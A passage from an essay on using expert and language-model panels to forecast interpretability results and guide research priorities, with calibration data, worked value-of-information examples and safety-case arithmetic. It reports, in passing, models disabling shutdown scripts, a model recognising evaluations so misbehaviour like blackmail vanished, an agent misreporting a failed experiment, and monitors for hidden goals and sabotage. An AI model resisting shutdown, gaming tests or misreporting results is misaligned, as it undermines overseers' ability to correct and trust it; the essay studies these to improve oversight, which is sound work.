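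The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance. The best researcher on each topic did better, averaging 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those researchers using the same 45 answers. A language model they had trained on 6,000 older pairs got 64.4%.

Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The researchers seem to have shared very little knowledge that could help with these pairs, and averaging their answers can't make up for that.

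With 45 pairs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also describe the pairs as a challenging subset, so the result may not apply to easier ones. The researchers who made the predictions gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether they knew they were guessing.

Some evidence from other sciences suggests that experts can tell which outcomes they are able to predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts in the natural sciences predicted only about 20% of experimental outcomes correctly, but their accuracy was about 80% on the outcomes they rated most predictable and only 5% on those they rated least predictable. An organiser could ask interpretability researchers to rate how predictable each outcome is when they answer, which would take seconds.

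Researchers have also tried predicting results in AI safety. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result in a long list would be. The list mixed the real results with plausible alternatives, so that being asked about a result didn't reveal that it was real. Evans, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), said the researchers found the real results highly surprising. Ratings of surprise can't be scored for calibration, but mixing real results with plausible alternatives is worth copying.

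The most direct precedent in interpretability is a questionnaire from early 2023 by TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. TurnTrout's team had studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. Before publishing any results, they asked readers for credences on specific findings, such as whether a probe halfway through the network would locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. One reader gave this a 60% probability and another gave it 70%.

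The same two readers disagreed widely about whether someone could easily steer the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing a small share of the activations by hand. One gave a 75% chance that this was impossible, and the other gave 7%. The team later reported in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* that a simple technique often worked, though not effortlessly, and that some places were harder to steer towards. This favours the reader who gave 7%, but "often" may not mean in at least 75% of mazes.

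Some of the questions began "We will conclude that", which made them partly about the team's opinions. The optimist declined to answer those and wrote "conclude what you want%". But most organisers should imitate the team's promise, made in advance, to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. Without that promise, a reader can guess from the planned write-up that a method worked.

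### What carries over to interpretability

Social scientists agree that a finding replicates if new data show a significant effect in the same direction. This test is crude, but everyone who bets on a replication knows what will settle the bet. Interpretability has no agreed test, so an organiser has to write one into each question. Even in the COVID-19 study, participants may have confused whether a result would replicate with whether it would generalise. People judging a circuit have more ways to misread the question.

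SCORE also gives a reason to ask separately about each claim in a finding. Besides replicating studies, its researchers checked whether the original results could be reproduced from the same data and whether other reasonable analyses supported them. For 143 papers, 74% of the original results reproduced at least approximately. When at least five analysts reanalysed each of 100 papers in their own way, 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size.

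Abatayo and colleagues found only weak correlations between measures of these three properties (0.30, −0.04 and −0.23), although the way SCORE selected papers probably distorted one of the correlations. If interpretability is similar, a panel's 90% probability for "this result reproduces" is weak evidence of whether the result would survive a different ablation method.

None of this evidence tests whether experts can judge if an explanation is correct, which is the hardest question. Fraser and colleagues point out that a claim can be highly replicable and still be a poor test of the hypothesis behind it. Forecasters who predict replications well have not shown that they can spot such claims.

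The missing base rate is easier to fix. Rerunning about 100 randomly chosen interpretability findings would show, to within ten percentage points, what share of such findings hold up on a given test. The organiser could give the panel that figure before it answers. The figure would need updating, because the third round of the contest suggests that an old base rate can be badly wrong for a new set of claims, and findings about small models may hold up more or less often than findings about large ones.

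Interpretability is well suited to testing expert forecasts because its experiments are easy to repeat. SCORE took seven years, and its main comparison of human forecasts used 37 replications. A team with research agents could plausibly rerun 200 interpretability experiments in weeks, which would more than halve the margin of error in measuring a panel's accuracy.

Reruns also seem to depend less on who does them, provided the instructions are precise. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), two AI models separately implemented the same 66 ideas for improving or worsening a machine-learning system. For 58 of the ideas, the two results differed by no more than a quarter of the typical spread, and for 25 they were identical. Most of the large differences came from ideas that left choices open or from runs that failed. These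 were ordinary training experiments, though, and circuits are more sensitive to analysis choices.

A panel should also have to predict better than a simple rule. In the COVID-19 study, the original p-value did at least as well as any of the human forecasts. Interpretability papers have no standard equivalent, but the stability figures that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard want researchers to report for their circuits could become one. If a panel can't outperform a formula based on how much a circuit changes between reruns, the organiser should use the formula and save the specialists' time for questions the formula doesn't cover.

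## Could language models serve as experts?

A busy researcher might answer twenty seed questions, but a language model can answer hundreds, so an organiser can measure its calibration far better. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time in the long run. On ten independent seed questions, this expert will usually get between four and nine hits, and a perfectly calibrated expert should expect nine. On 300 such questions, the share of hits will usually fall between 65% and 75%, far enough below 90% to show that the expert is overconfident.

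The organiser could then correct the ranges instead of just giving the model less weight. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, making every range about 60% wider would raise the share that contain the true value from 70% to 90%, at least for target questions that resemble the seed questions.

A language model can answer seed questions quickly, but producing them takes time. If a person needs an hour to check each experiment, 300 separate experiments would take 300 hours. The organiser could save time by taking 15 seeds from each of 20 networks. Calleo's formula for seeds from the same network gives a design effect of 1 + 0.105 × 14, or about 2.5, again assuming a correlation of 0.3. The 300 seeds would be worth about 120 independent ones, still far more than any researcher would answer.

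### Model panels and human panels

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, built panels from five copies of one model. The prompt gave each copy a different persona, such as a malware analyst. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the reported runs cost about $530 in total.

In one test, Lorenz and Fritz took the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for averaging the remaining results. The correlation between estimates and true values was 0.91 to 0.98.

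These correlations slightly overstate the panellists' skill. One benchmark mixes three kinds of task, and anyone could see from the other results that agents are much better at fixing security flaws than at finding them. Within a single kind of task, the correlation was only 0.71. The panellists' ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals, so an organiser who wants to use the classical model should ask for quantiles instead.

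They also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, by Murray and colleagues (2025), two human panels estimated how much AI would help people write malicious software, and the two panels' answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's answers differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points, and Claude's by 12.8. The gaps between models and humans were large on other questions. Both models estimated that ice-sheet melt would raise sea level by about 65 mm by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. Nobody knows the true answers to these questions, so agreement with people is weaker evidence than the benchmark test.

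### Cooke's weights applied to models

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* used seven models and multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options, from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Each model gave a probability for every option, and its weight in each subject depended on its seed answers:

weight ∝ e^(average of ln(probability given to the correct option))

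This weighting penalizes weak performers less than the classical model does, because it has no p-value and no cut-off. A language model that typically assigns 60% probability to the correct option gets only twice the weight of one that typically assigns it 30%.

Going from five seeds per subject to fifty raised the weighted panel's accuracy by only about 1.6 percentage points. In the main comparison, which used a fifth of the questions as seeds, the weighted panel got 87.78% right and a simple average got 83.81%. But the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 87.97%, and its Brier score was the same as the weighted panel's. The panel's advantage was that it made fewer confident mistakes, giving more than 70% probability to a wrong option on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude alone.

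Equal weights make sense for a human panel partly because ten or twenty seeds can't reliably identify the best experts. Models can answer hundreds, which mostly removes this problem, so performance weights are a better choice for them. However, the seeds and targets in this study came from the same exam, and the weights may work less well when the seeds differ from the targets.

### A test on safety cases

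A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for probabilities for the individual steps of such an argument. The copies answered in up to five rounds, with a summary of the group's answers after each.

They first tried the panel on 100 Metaculus questions posted after the model's training data ended, and found it better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. This is surprising for such a weak model, since GPT-4o-mini had a Brier score of 0.27 on 334 Metaculus questions in Lu (2025), *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the human forecasters', which can improve calibration without making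 it easier to tell which events will happen.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in a safety case about cyberattacks. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs gave similar numbers, which they count as a benefit, but a panel that answers "about two thirds" to nearly everything will also be consistent. Their weighting has a similar weakness, since it favours copies that change their answers least between rounds, whether or not those answers are right.

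### How models compare with the best human forecasters

Newer systems forecast much better, and the best are now roughly level with the best people on ordinary questions about politics and economics. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Humans still took the top four individual places. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place in a separate contest, the Summer Metaculus Cup, on 20 August.

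In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the Institute lists the same caveat.

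A more important criticism for elicitation is that a system can do well on some ForecastBench questions by copying the current prediction-market price supplied with them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August no forecaster, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. If an organiser shows a model the human panel's average, the model's answer may likewise add nothing to it.

Interpretability questions are also unlike most questions in these contests. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that both human and AI superforecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. About a year ago, models were also significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

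Many interpretability questions are conditional too, such as how far accuracy would fall if someone switched off a certain attention head. These are much easier to score than questions about elections, since researchers can rerun a neural network with exactly one thing changed. Alexander describes a plan to test models on a strategy game because researchers can likewise reload a saved game and change one thing.

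### Seeds the model has already seen

A language model may have trained on nearly every interpretability paper, so it may remember many more published numbers than a human specialist would. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether models were recalling published results on Cybench, the oldest of their benchmarks. When they asked for each agent's success rate without showing the other results, the errors were 2.7 times as large for Claude and 4.2 times as large for GPT-5.1. When they counted only results published after each model's training cut-off, the errors rose by one or two points at most, which could be chance. Memory therefore explains little of the models' success on Cybench. But MMLU-Pro has been public since 2024, so some of the seven models may owe part of their weight to remembered answers.

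The best remedy is to write the seed questions after the newest model's training cut-off and keep the results private until every model has answered. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench avoids contamination by asking about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. An interpretability organiser can do the same by collecting the models' answers before running the experiments. The models should have no internet access, or access only to a fixed set of documents. Once the results are public, the organiser will need new seed questions for the next generation of models.

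### Five personas are not five experts

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 points on average and by only 0.5 after they saw the group's answers. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. If five panellists' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the panel is equivalent to only about 1.1 independent experts.

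For one question, the experts' briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The organisers wanted estimates of the average among victims who pay, but they worded the question as the average over all successful attacks. Four of the five panellists on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. The models' reading was defensible, but because most panellists shared it, the panels' medians were about a third of the human median.

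Group feedback made this worse. The one Claude panellist that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the feedback showed that it was unusually high. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten panellists started from a figure within 6% of $550,000.

An organiser should therefore use models from several developers, count each model once, and keep the first-round answers. With hundreds of seeds, the organiser can also measure how strongly the models' errors are correlated, which twenty seeds can't show reliably for people. Adding more models can make the group perform worse. In the contest Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, compared with 0.26 for the best ten.

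The ransomware question also suggests using models for a more modest job, testing the wording of questions before any human expert sees them. For a few dollars, an organiser can put a draft question to several models and check whether they read it differently. The check should cover the models' reasoning as well as their final explanations, because Claude's explanations never mentioned the multiplication.

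### Sensitivity to the prompt

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on the prompt. Lu gave models the same news summaries but sometimes asked for a fictional conversation between two famous forecasters instead of a direct answer. With the fictional prompt, the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, and the model fell from first place to fifth out of 12. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the prompt, but a weight based on a model's accuracy with one prompt may be wrong for another.

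The organiser should treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate expert, and use exactly the same prompt for seeds and targets. Averaging over three or four reasonable wordings would also help, provided the organiser chooses them before seeing any results.

### Models with a stake in the answer

If the panel had to judge whether Claude uses "France" as an intermediate step to reach "euro", a Claude model serving as an expert would probably have trained on Anthropic's account of that finding. Anthropic also shaped how the model describes itself. The model's explanation of how it reached "euro" would itself be output, and may not match what happened inside the network.

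Barrett and colleagues describe a similar problem among people, since developers who write a safety case for their own system want to reach a particular conclusion. They propose bringing in outsiders to look for flaws. Their own panel shows why models may need outside review too. GPT-4o-mini gave a low probability to only one possible flaw, that models scheme and get around their safety training (19%). That estimate may have been sensible, but nobody should have to rely on a language model alone for it.

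The simplest rule, as with human experts, is to exclude a model's probability when the claim is about that model or its maker's work. For less direct conflicts, an organiser can have each model estimate the same result twice in separate sessions, once with the real developer's name and once with a rival's. This wouldn't work on people, because they would remember the first version. Some change is reasonable, since the developer's name is relevant information. But if only Claude's estimates rise when Anthropic is the named developer, that looks like partiality.

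### When to run the experiment instead

An obvious objection to using language models as experts is that an AI agent could often run the experiment instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a specialised system that took five minutes and $8 to make one forecast. Switching off a component in a small open model may cost no more, and it gives the actual result rather than a probability.

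For many claims the objection is right. If the model and code are open, an agent can check whether a result reproduces, so no panel is needed to estimate this. The agent can also test whether the finding holds in another open model, and try 100 random combinations of analysis settings, which is enough to estimate the share in which the finding survives to within about ten percentage points. The organiser should still ask the experts for a quick prediction before the agent starts, because the result will then provide another seed question.

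Someone also has to judge whether the agent ran the experiment properly, because an agent may report a failed result as strong evidence, as one did with its Mary-and-John circuit. When an experiment is expensive or its result is surprising, it may be worth asking experts how likely a careful rerun is to give the same result.

Elicitation remains useful where the experiment is impossible or very expensive. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of Claude or Gemini, nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and thousands of runs on a very large network may cost too much. An agent could run the experiment on twenty open models, and a panel could estimate the result for the untested one. This is probably the best use of language models as interpretability experts. It is close to the benchmark task on which Lorenz and Fritz got errors of about five points.

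The panel would be less reliable if the closed model were more capable than all the open ones. On one of the three benchmarks, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. An organiser should therefore hide the results for the largest open models first, to test how well the panel extrapolates to more capable models.

Agents can't settle whether an explanation is correct, because there is no agreed test for them to run. Even hundreds of seed questions about ablations can't establish whether a model judges explanations well. For claims about whether an explanation is correct, an organiser could publish the models' probabilities next to the human panel's, but shouldn't average the two.

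## How could the probabilities guide research priorities?

A panel's estimate of 70% is worth obtaining only if someone would have acted differently on an estimate of 40%. Economists measure this with the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Calculating it requires a probability, a list of options and an estimate of what each option is worth. The calculation can show that it's worth testing a finding nearly everyone believes but not one everyone is unsure about.

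### A worked example

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to build a monitor around a disputed circuit for deception. Building it would gain the lab 10 if the finding is true and lose it 6 if the finding is false. A monitor based on an ordinary probe would gain the lab 2 either way. All three figures are in the same unit, which could be person-years or millions of pounds.

If the lab's credence in the finding is p, the programme is worth on average

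10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

This equals 2 when p is 0.5, so the break-even probability is 50%. The lab should build on the circuit if p is higher than that and use the probe if p is lower.

At exactly 50%, both options have an expected value of 2. If the lab could learn the truth before choosing, it would get 10 when the finding is true and 2 when it is false. The average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so learning the truth first would add 6 − 2 = 4.

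Real replications are sometimes wrong. Suppose one confirms 80% of true findings and 20% of false ones. Half the time it will confirm the finding, and the lab's credence will rise to 80%, which makes the programme worth 16 × 0.8 − 6 = 6.8. The other half of the time the credence will fall to 20%, and the lab will use the probe and get 2. The average is 0.5 × 6.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.4, so the replication is worth 2.4.

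If the lab instead starts at 90%, the programme is worth 16 × 0.9 − 6 = 8.4. Knowing for certain whether the finding is true would raise the lab's average to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, a gain of 0.8. The replication will fail 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), but after a failure the finding is still 69% likely to be true (0.18 ÷ 0.26), and the programme is worth 5.1. The lab would go ahead whatever the result, so the replication is worth nothing.

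| Credence before the test | Value of certainty | Value of a replication that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 |

The lab also has to subtract the cost of the replication. If that cost is 1, the replication is worth running only when the credence is between roughly one third and two thirds.

A more accurate test can still be worth running when the probability is 90%. If a replication gives the right answer 80% of the time, a failure divides the odds by four, which isn't enough to bring odds of 9 to 1 below even. If it gives the right answer 95% of the time, a failure divides the odds by 19, which is enough, and with the same payoffs the replication would be worth 0.4.

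All of this assumes the credence is well calibrated. If a panel says 90% about findings that hold only 70% of the time, the lab will skip replications that are worth 0.8 each. Overconfidence therefore leads the lab to test too little and to make bad decisions.

### Which findings to test first

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* argues that replication is most useful when a finding is uncertain and could affect research or policy. It suggests that accurate forecasts could identify findings so likely or so unlikely to hold up that they don't need to be replicated. Skipping replication is sensible for most such findings, but it can be very risky when a mistake would cause serious harm.

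Three invented findings show why:

| Finding | Credence | Pays if true | Pays if false | Alternative | Break-even | Value of the 80% replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail of how GPT-2 handles names | 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.24 |
| The deception circuit, as a basis for a research programme | 70% | 10 | −6 | 2 | 50% | 0.8 |
| A probe for sabotage, as a lab's only safeguard | 95% | 10 | −190 | 0 | 95% | 5.7 |

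The first finding is the most uncertain but the least worth testing, because little depends on it. Experts are surest about the third, yet testing it is worth over twenty times as much as testing the first. This is because one failed replication would bring the credence below the break-even point, and the lab would avoid a possible loss of 190. If the credence in that probe were only 50%, the same replication would be worthless, because even a success would raise the credence only to 80%, which is still too low to justify relying on the probe.

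An organiser should rank findings by how much depends on them and by whether a test within budget could move the probability across the break-even point, where the decision would change. Uncertainty about a finding affects its rank only through the second criterion.

It is hard to work out what depends on an interpretability finding, because researchers reuse each other's methods without listing every assumption. Lan and colleagues propose auditing systems that record which experiments, assumptions and other claims each claim relies on. If twenty papers used the same way of corrupting prompts, such a record would show that testing that method once could matter more than replicating any single paper. Lan and colleagues also mention Second Look Research, a project that aims to replicate interpretability and safety studies. A ranked list would help such a project choose what to replicate.

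### United at 50%, or split between 10% and 90%

The average of ten experts' probabilities is 50% whether all ten say 50% or five say 10% and five say 90%, but the two cases call for different studies.

When all ten experts say 50%, they probably have too little evidence, and the natural next step is a new experiment on the claim itself. A replication that is right 80% of the time would move them all to 80% or 20%, depending on the result.

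The same replication would settle much less on the split panel. After a success, the believers would move from 90% to 97% and the doubters from 10% to 31%, for an average of 64%. With the payoffs from the worked example, the replication would be worth about 1.1 instead of 2.4. The organiser could bring the average back to 80% by giving more weight to the camp that predicted the result better, but the other camp would have to accept that.

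Even this assumes that both camps trust the replication. A doubter who thinks that right and wrong explanations each pass the test 80% of the time will learn nothing from a success.

Before running an experiment, the organiser should find out why the panel is split. The simplest check is to ask each expert to restate the claim, since they may have interpreted it differently. If they agree on the claim, the two camps may have seen different evidence, such as an unpublished failure, and sharing it could bring their estimates closer within a day.

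If experts have seen the same evidence and still disagree, they probably disagree about the method. For example, Lan and colleagues describe two contradictory papers whose results could not be compared because their methods differed. Repeating either paper exactly would probably have reproduced its numbers without resolving the dispute.

For a dispute like that, the organiser should test the methods on a network whose mechanism is already known, and on one with random weights. Both camps should first write down their predictions and what result would move them to 50%. If nobody in one camp can name such a result, another experiment is unlikely to change that camp's mind.

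### What DeepMind's change of direction depended on

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) sets out the new approach. The team chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI, tries simple methods first, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for problems expected later.

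The decision depends partly on what the team wants, such as work that pays off within about ten years, which a panel can't settle. It also depends on factual claims about methods. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. This turned out to be mostly false. Nanda and colleagues mention one counterexample, a study in which sparse autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though even there they did worse on English-only data.

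In January 2024, an organiser could have asked a panel:

> On how many of 20 named datasets will a classifier built from sparse autoencoder features beat an ordinary probe when the test data differ from the training data?

Getting an answer would probably have taken weeks, and much of a team's work for the year depended on claims like this one. If the panel had been 85% sure that the new classifiers would win on most of the datasets, a test that is right 95% of the time would still have been worth 0.8, using the payoffs from the worked example.

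Nanda and colleagues also describe Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, in which the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to "this is a test", and the rate rose to about 8%. The team got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues say that a year earlier they "would certainly have predicted" that sparse autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier.

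That 8% also depends on the choice of direction to subtract. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone, which is one of the behaviours at issue. Subtracting a direction might cause misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to tests, although Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened here. A panel could have estimated how many of 20 such directions would raise the rate above 4%.

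The answer may not have changed DeepMind's plans. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda described the case as one of several influential ones. The post calls the case "not a crux", since the team drew the same lessons from many projects. An organiser should ask a team whether the result would change its plans before paying to replicate an example it emphasises.

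Whether complete reverse-engineering is possible may matter less than it seems too. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Nanda for the podcast 80,000 Hours, writes that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". But Nanda and colleagues also think that near-complete reverse-engineering isn't needed, so even a 45% chance of success might not change their minds. A better question for a panel would be how often simple methods are enough:

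> For how many of 20 safety problems that AI developers first report in 2026 will the best published solution at the end of 2027 use only prompting, probes, steering or the model's written reasoning?

DeepMind's choice would look strong if the panel expected 18, but the case for developing more complicated methods would be much better if it expected six.

### What Anthropic's change depended on

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully explaining how networks work and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

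Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people who only read a model's output will miss more, and monitors that inspect its activations will become more important.

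DeepMind's post relies more on written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, and the DeepMind team concluded from its reasoning that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown did, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally, so the remedy didn't fully generalise. The two labs' emphases may differ more because the posts were written a year apart than because the labs disagree, but it matters to both how long written reasoning will stay informative.

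A panel could estimate the probability that an activation monitor will be needed, though a precise figure may not be necessary. Suppose that lacking a needed monitor would cost ten times as much as building one. The break-even probability is then 10%, so a lab should build the monitor whether the panel's estimate is 50% or 80%.

Whether the monitors work is more useful to ask about. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. Lindsey considers such tools promising but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the text may describe thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to the description. An organiser could ask:

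> Researchers train hidden goals into 100 models and leave another 100 without any. If the tool's threshold is set so that it falsely flags one of the normal models, how many of the hidden goals will it detect that someone reading the models' written reasoning misses?

An answer near zero would undermine one of the main reasons for the investment. Nanda and colleagues support tests of this kind but point out a weakness in an earlier one. In that test, the researchers looking for a hidden goal had a dataset that included the documents used to instil it, so some of them could find the goal with little more than a clever text search. The organiser should keep those documents secret.

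### One finding inside a safety case

A safety case often combines several claims that must all be true. Suppose a lab argues that a model is safe to use because a monitor would catch any attempt at sabotage. The argument might have five steps:

1. The finding behind the monitor holds in the model the lab will release.
2. The monitor responds to plans for sabotage, and not just to words about sabotage.
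3. It also works on inputs unlike those in the tests.
4. The model can't hide its plans from it.
5. Staff act on the alarms in time.

A panel's credence in the interpretability finding is the probability for the first step. If every step has a 90% chance of being true and the steps are independent, the whole argument has a chance of

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Each step would need about 99% confidence to give 95% confidence in the whole. Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. Even with only seven parts, 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about uncertain future events.

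They got the same result by adding up the doubts, which doesn't require independence. If each of the five steps has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 50%, so the argument has at least a 50% chance of being sound. That chance can be no higher than 90%, which it would reach if all five steps always failed together. The organiser can get a more exact figure by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones hold, and multiplying the answers. This matters for interpretability because several steps may depend on the same patching method.

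Extra work usually helps most on the weakest step of an argument. If the first step has a probability of 60% and each of the other four has one of 90%, the whole argument has a probability of 39%. Raising the first step by five points adds 3.3 points to the argument's probability, while raising one of the others by five adds 2.2. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers also consider how likely each possible flaw is to be real, whether it would break the logic of the argument, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

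Adding a second, independent argument can help more than improving the first. If the monitor argument has a 59% chance of being sound, and an independent argument that the model isn't capable of serious sabotage has an 80% chance, the probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.41 × 0.2, or about 92%. An interpretability finding with a credence of 70% is much better suited to a safety case that also has other arguments than to one that relies on it alone.

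### What could go wrong when labs use the numbers

A figure like 62% looks more exact than any panel can be. This hardly matters in the worked example, because a replication that subtracts 1 from the payoff is worth running at both 55% and 65%. The payoffs are a bigger source of false precision. If the loss from a false finding were 14 instead of 6, the break-even probability would rise from 50% to 67%, and few labs could say which loss is more accurate. The analyst should try several sets of payoffs and report whether the decision changes. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but also found that trying can improve the safety case.

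Publishing a credence may distort later ones. Suppose a panel publishes 80%, and the experts on the next panel would privately say 40% but move halfway towards the published figure. The second panel will report 60%, which looks like partial support for the first even though there is no new evidence. Organisers can reduce this effect by recruiting people who haven't seen the earlier result, or by keeping it private until the second panel has answered. A high published credence may also discourage anyone from testing the finding, which would leave any error undetected. A lab should therefore spend part of its replication budget, perhaps a tenth, on findings chosen at random. These replications would also provide seed questions and an up-to-date base rate.

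Unpopular ideas are harder to protect. A commenter on DeepMind's post argues that nobody could have predicted how the most important breakthroughs would prove useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research might produce the most important insights, but still think the field has too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most.

The calculation can favor long shots. An idea worth 100 if true and -6 if false beats a guaranteed 2 at any credence above about 7.5%. But the decision then depends on whether the panel says 5% or 10%, and the panel would have to judge a great many such ideas before anyone could tell whether about 5% of those it rated at 5% were true. It would be wiser to set aside some money for long shots and allocate it without using the panel's probabilities.

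Panels could also help people with unpopular views get a hearing. Another reader of DeepMind's post calls the disappointing results of mechanistic interpretability "entirely foreseeable" and complains that the approach dominated for years. This is easy to say in hindsight, but if sceptics had recorded their probabilities in 2023, we could now check how much they foresaw, and those who were right would have a stronger claim to be heard.

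*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises proxy tasks, but its objection may also be the most serious one to setting research priorities by elicited probabilities. It argues that when researchers have to beat simple methods on a metric, work survives by passing that test, whether or not it leads to understanding. Elicitation could have the same effect. Organisers can write good questions about ablations and monitors much more easily than about whether an explanation is correct, so a lab that funds only claims with well-tested credences would gradually stop trying to explain networks. Nanda and colleagues reply that proxy tasks can test understanding too, for instance by asking researchers to find a hidden goal. This answers only part of the objection, because researchers can find a goal without explaining how the network pursues it.

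People who depend on research funding may also skew their answers. If replication money goes to findings near the break-even point, an expert who hopes to be paid for a replication has a reason to say 50%. One dishonest answer can change a replication's apparent value. In a panel of ten with an average of 85%, the 80% replication is worth nothing. If one member who believes 90% says 10%, the average falls to 77%, and the replication appears to be worth 0.24. The median would hardly move, so it is worth checking before spending any money.

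If someone tested the finding, that answer would get a much worse expected Brier score, 0.73 instead of 0.09. But answers about untested findings are never scored, which is another reason to test some findings at random. Organisers should also avoid telling experts the break-even probability before they answer. Commercial motives may be stronger than academic ones, since a published credence in a finding like Cammarata's could have affected Goodfire's price in the talks that The Information reported.

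A panel of twelve experts working for two days each would take 24 working days, and the organiser might need another two months, for a total of about three person-months. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability. If a panel redirected 5% of a group of 45 for a year, it would affect 27 person-months of work. The panel would make up for the time it took if that work became about 11% more valuable. If only one panel in four changed anything, the redirected work would have to become about 44% more valuable. A panel therefore makes sense for a finding that a whole team would base its work on, but not for one that an agent can check in an afternoon.

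### Have such probabilities ever changed a budget?

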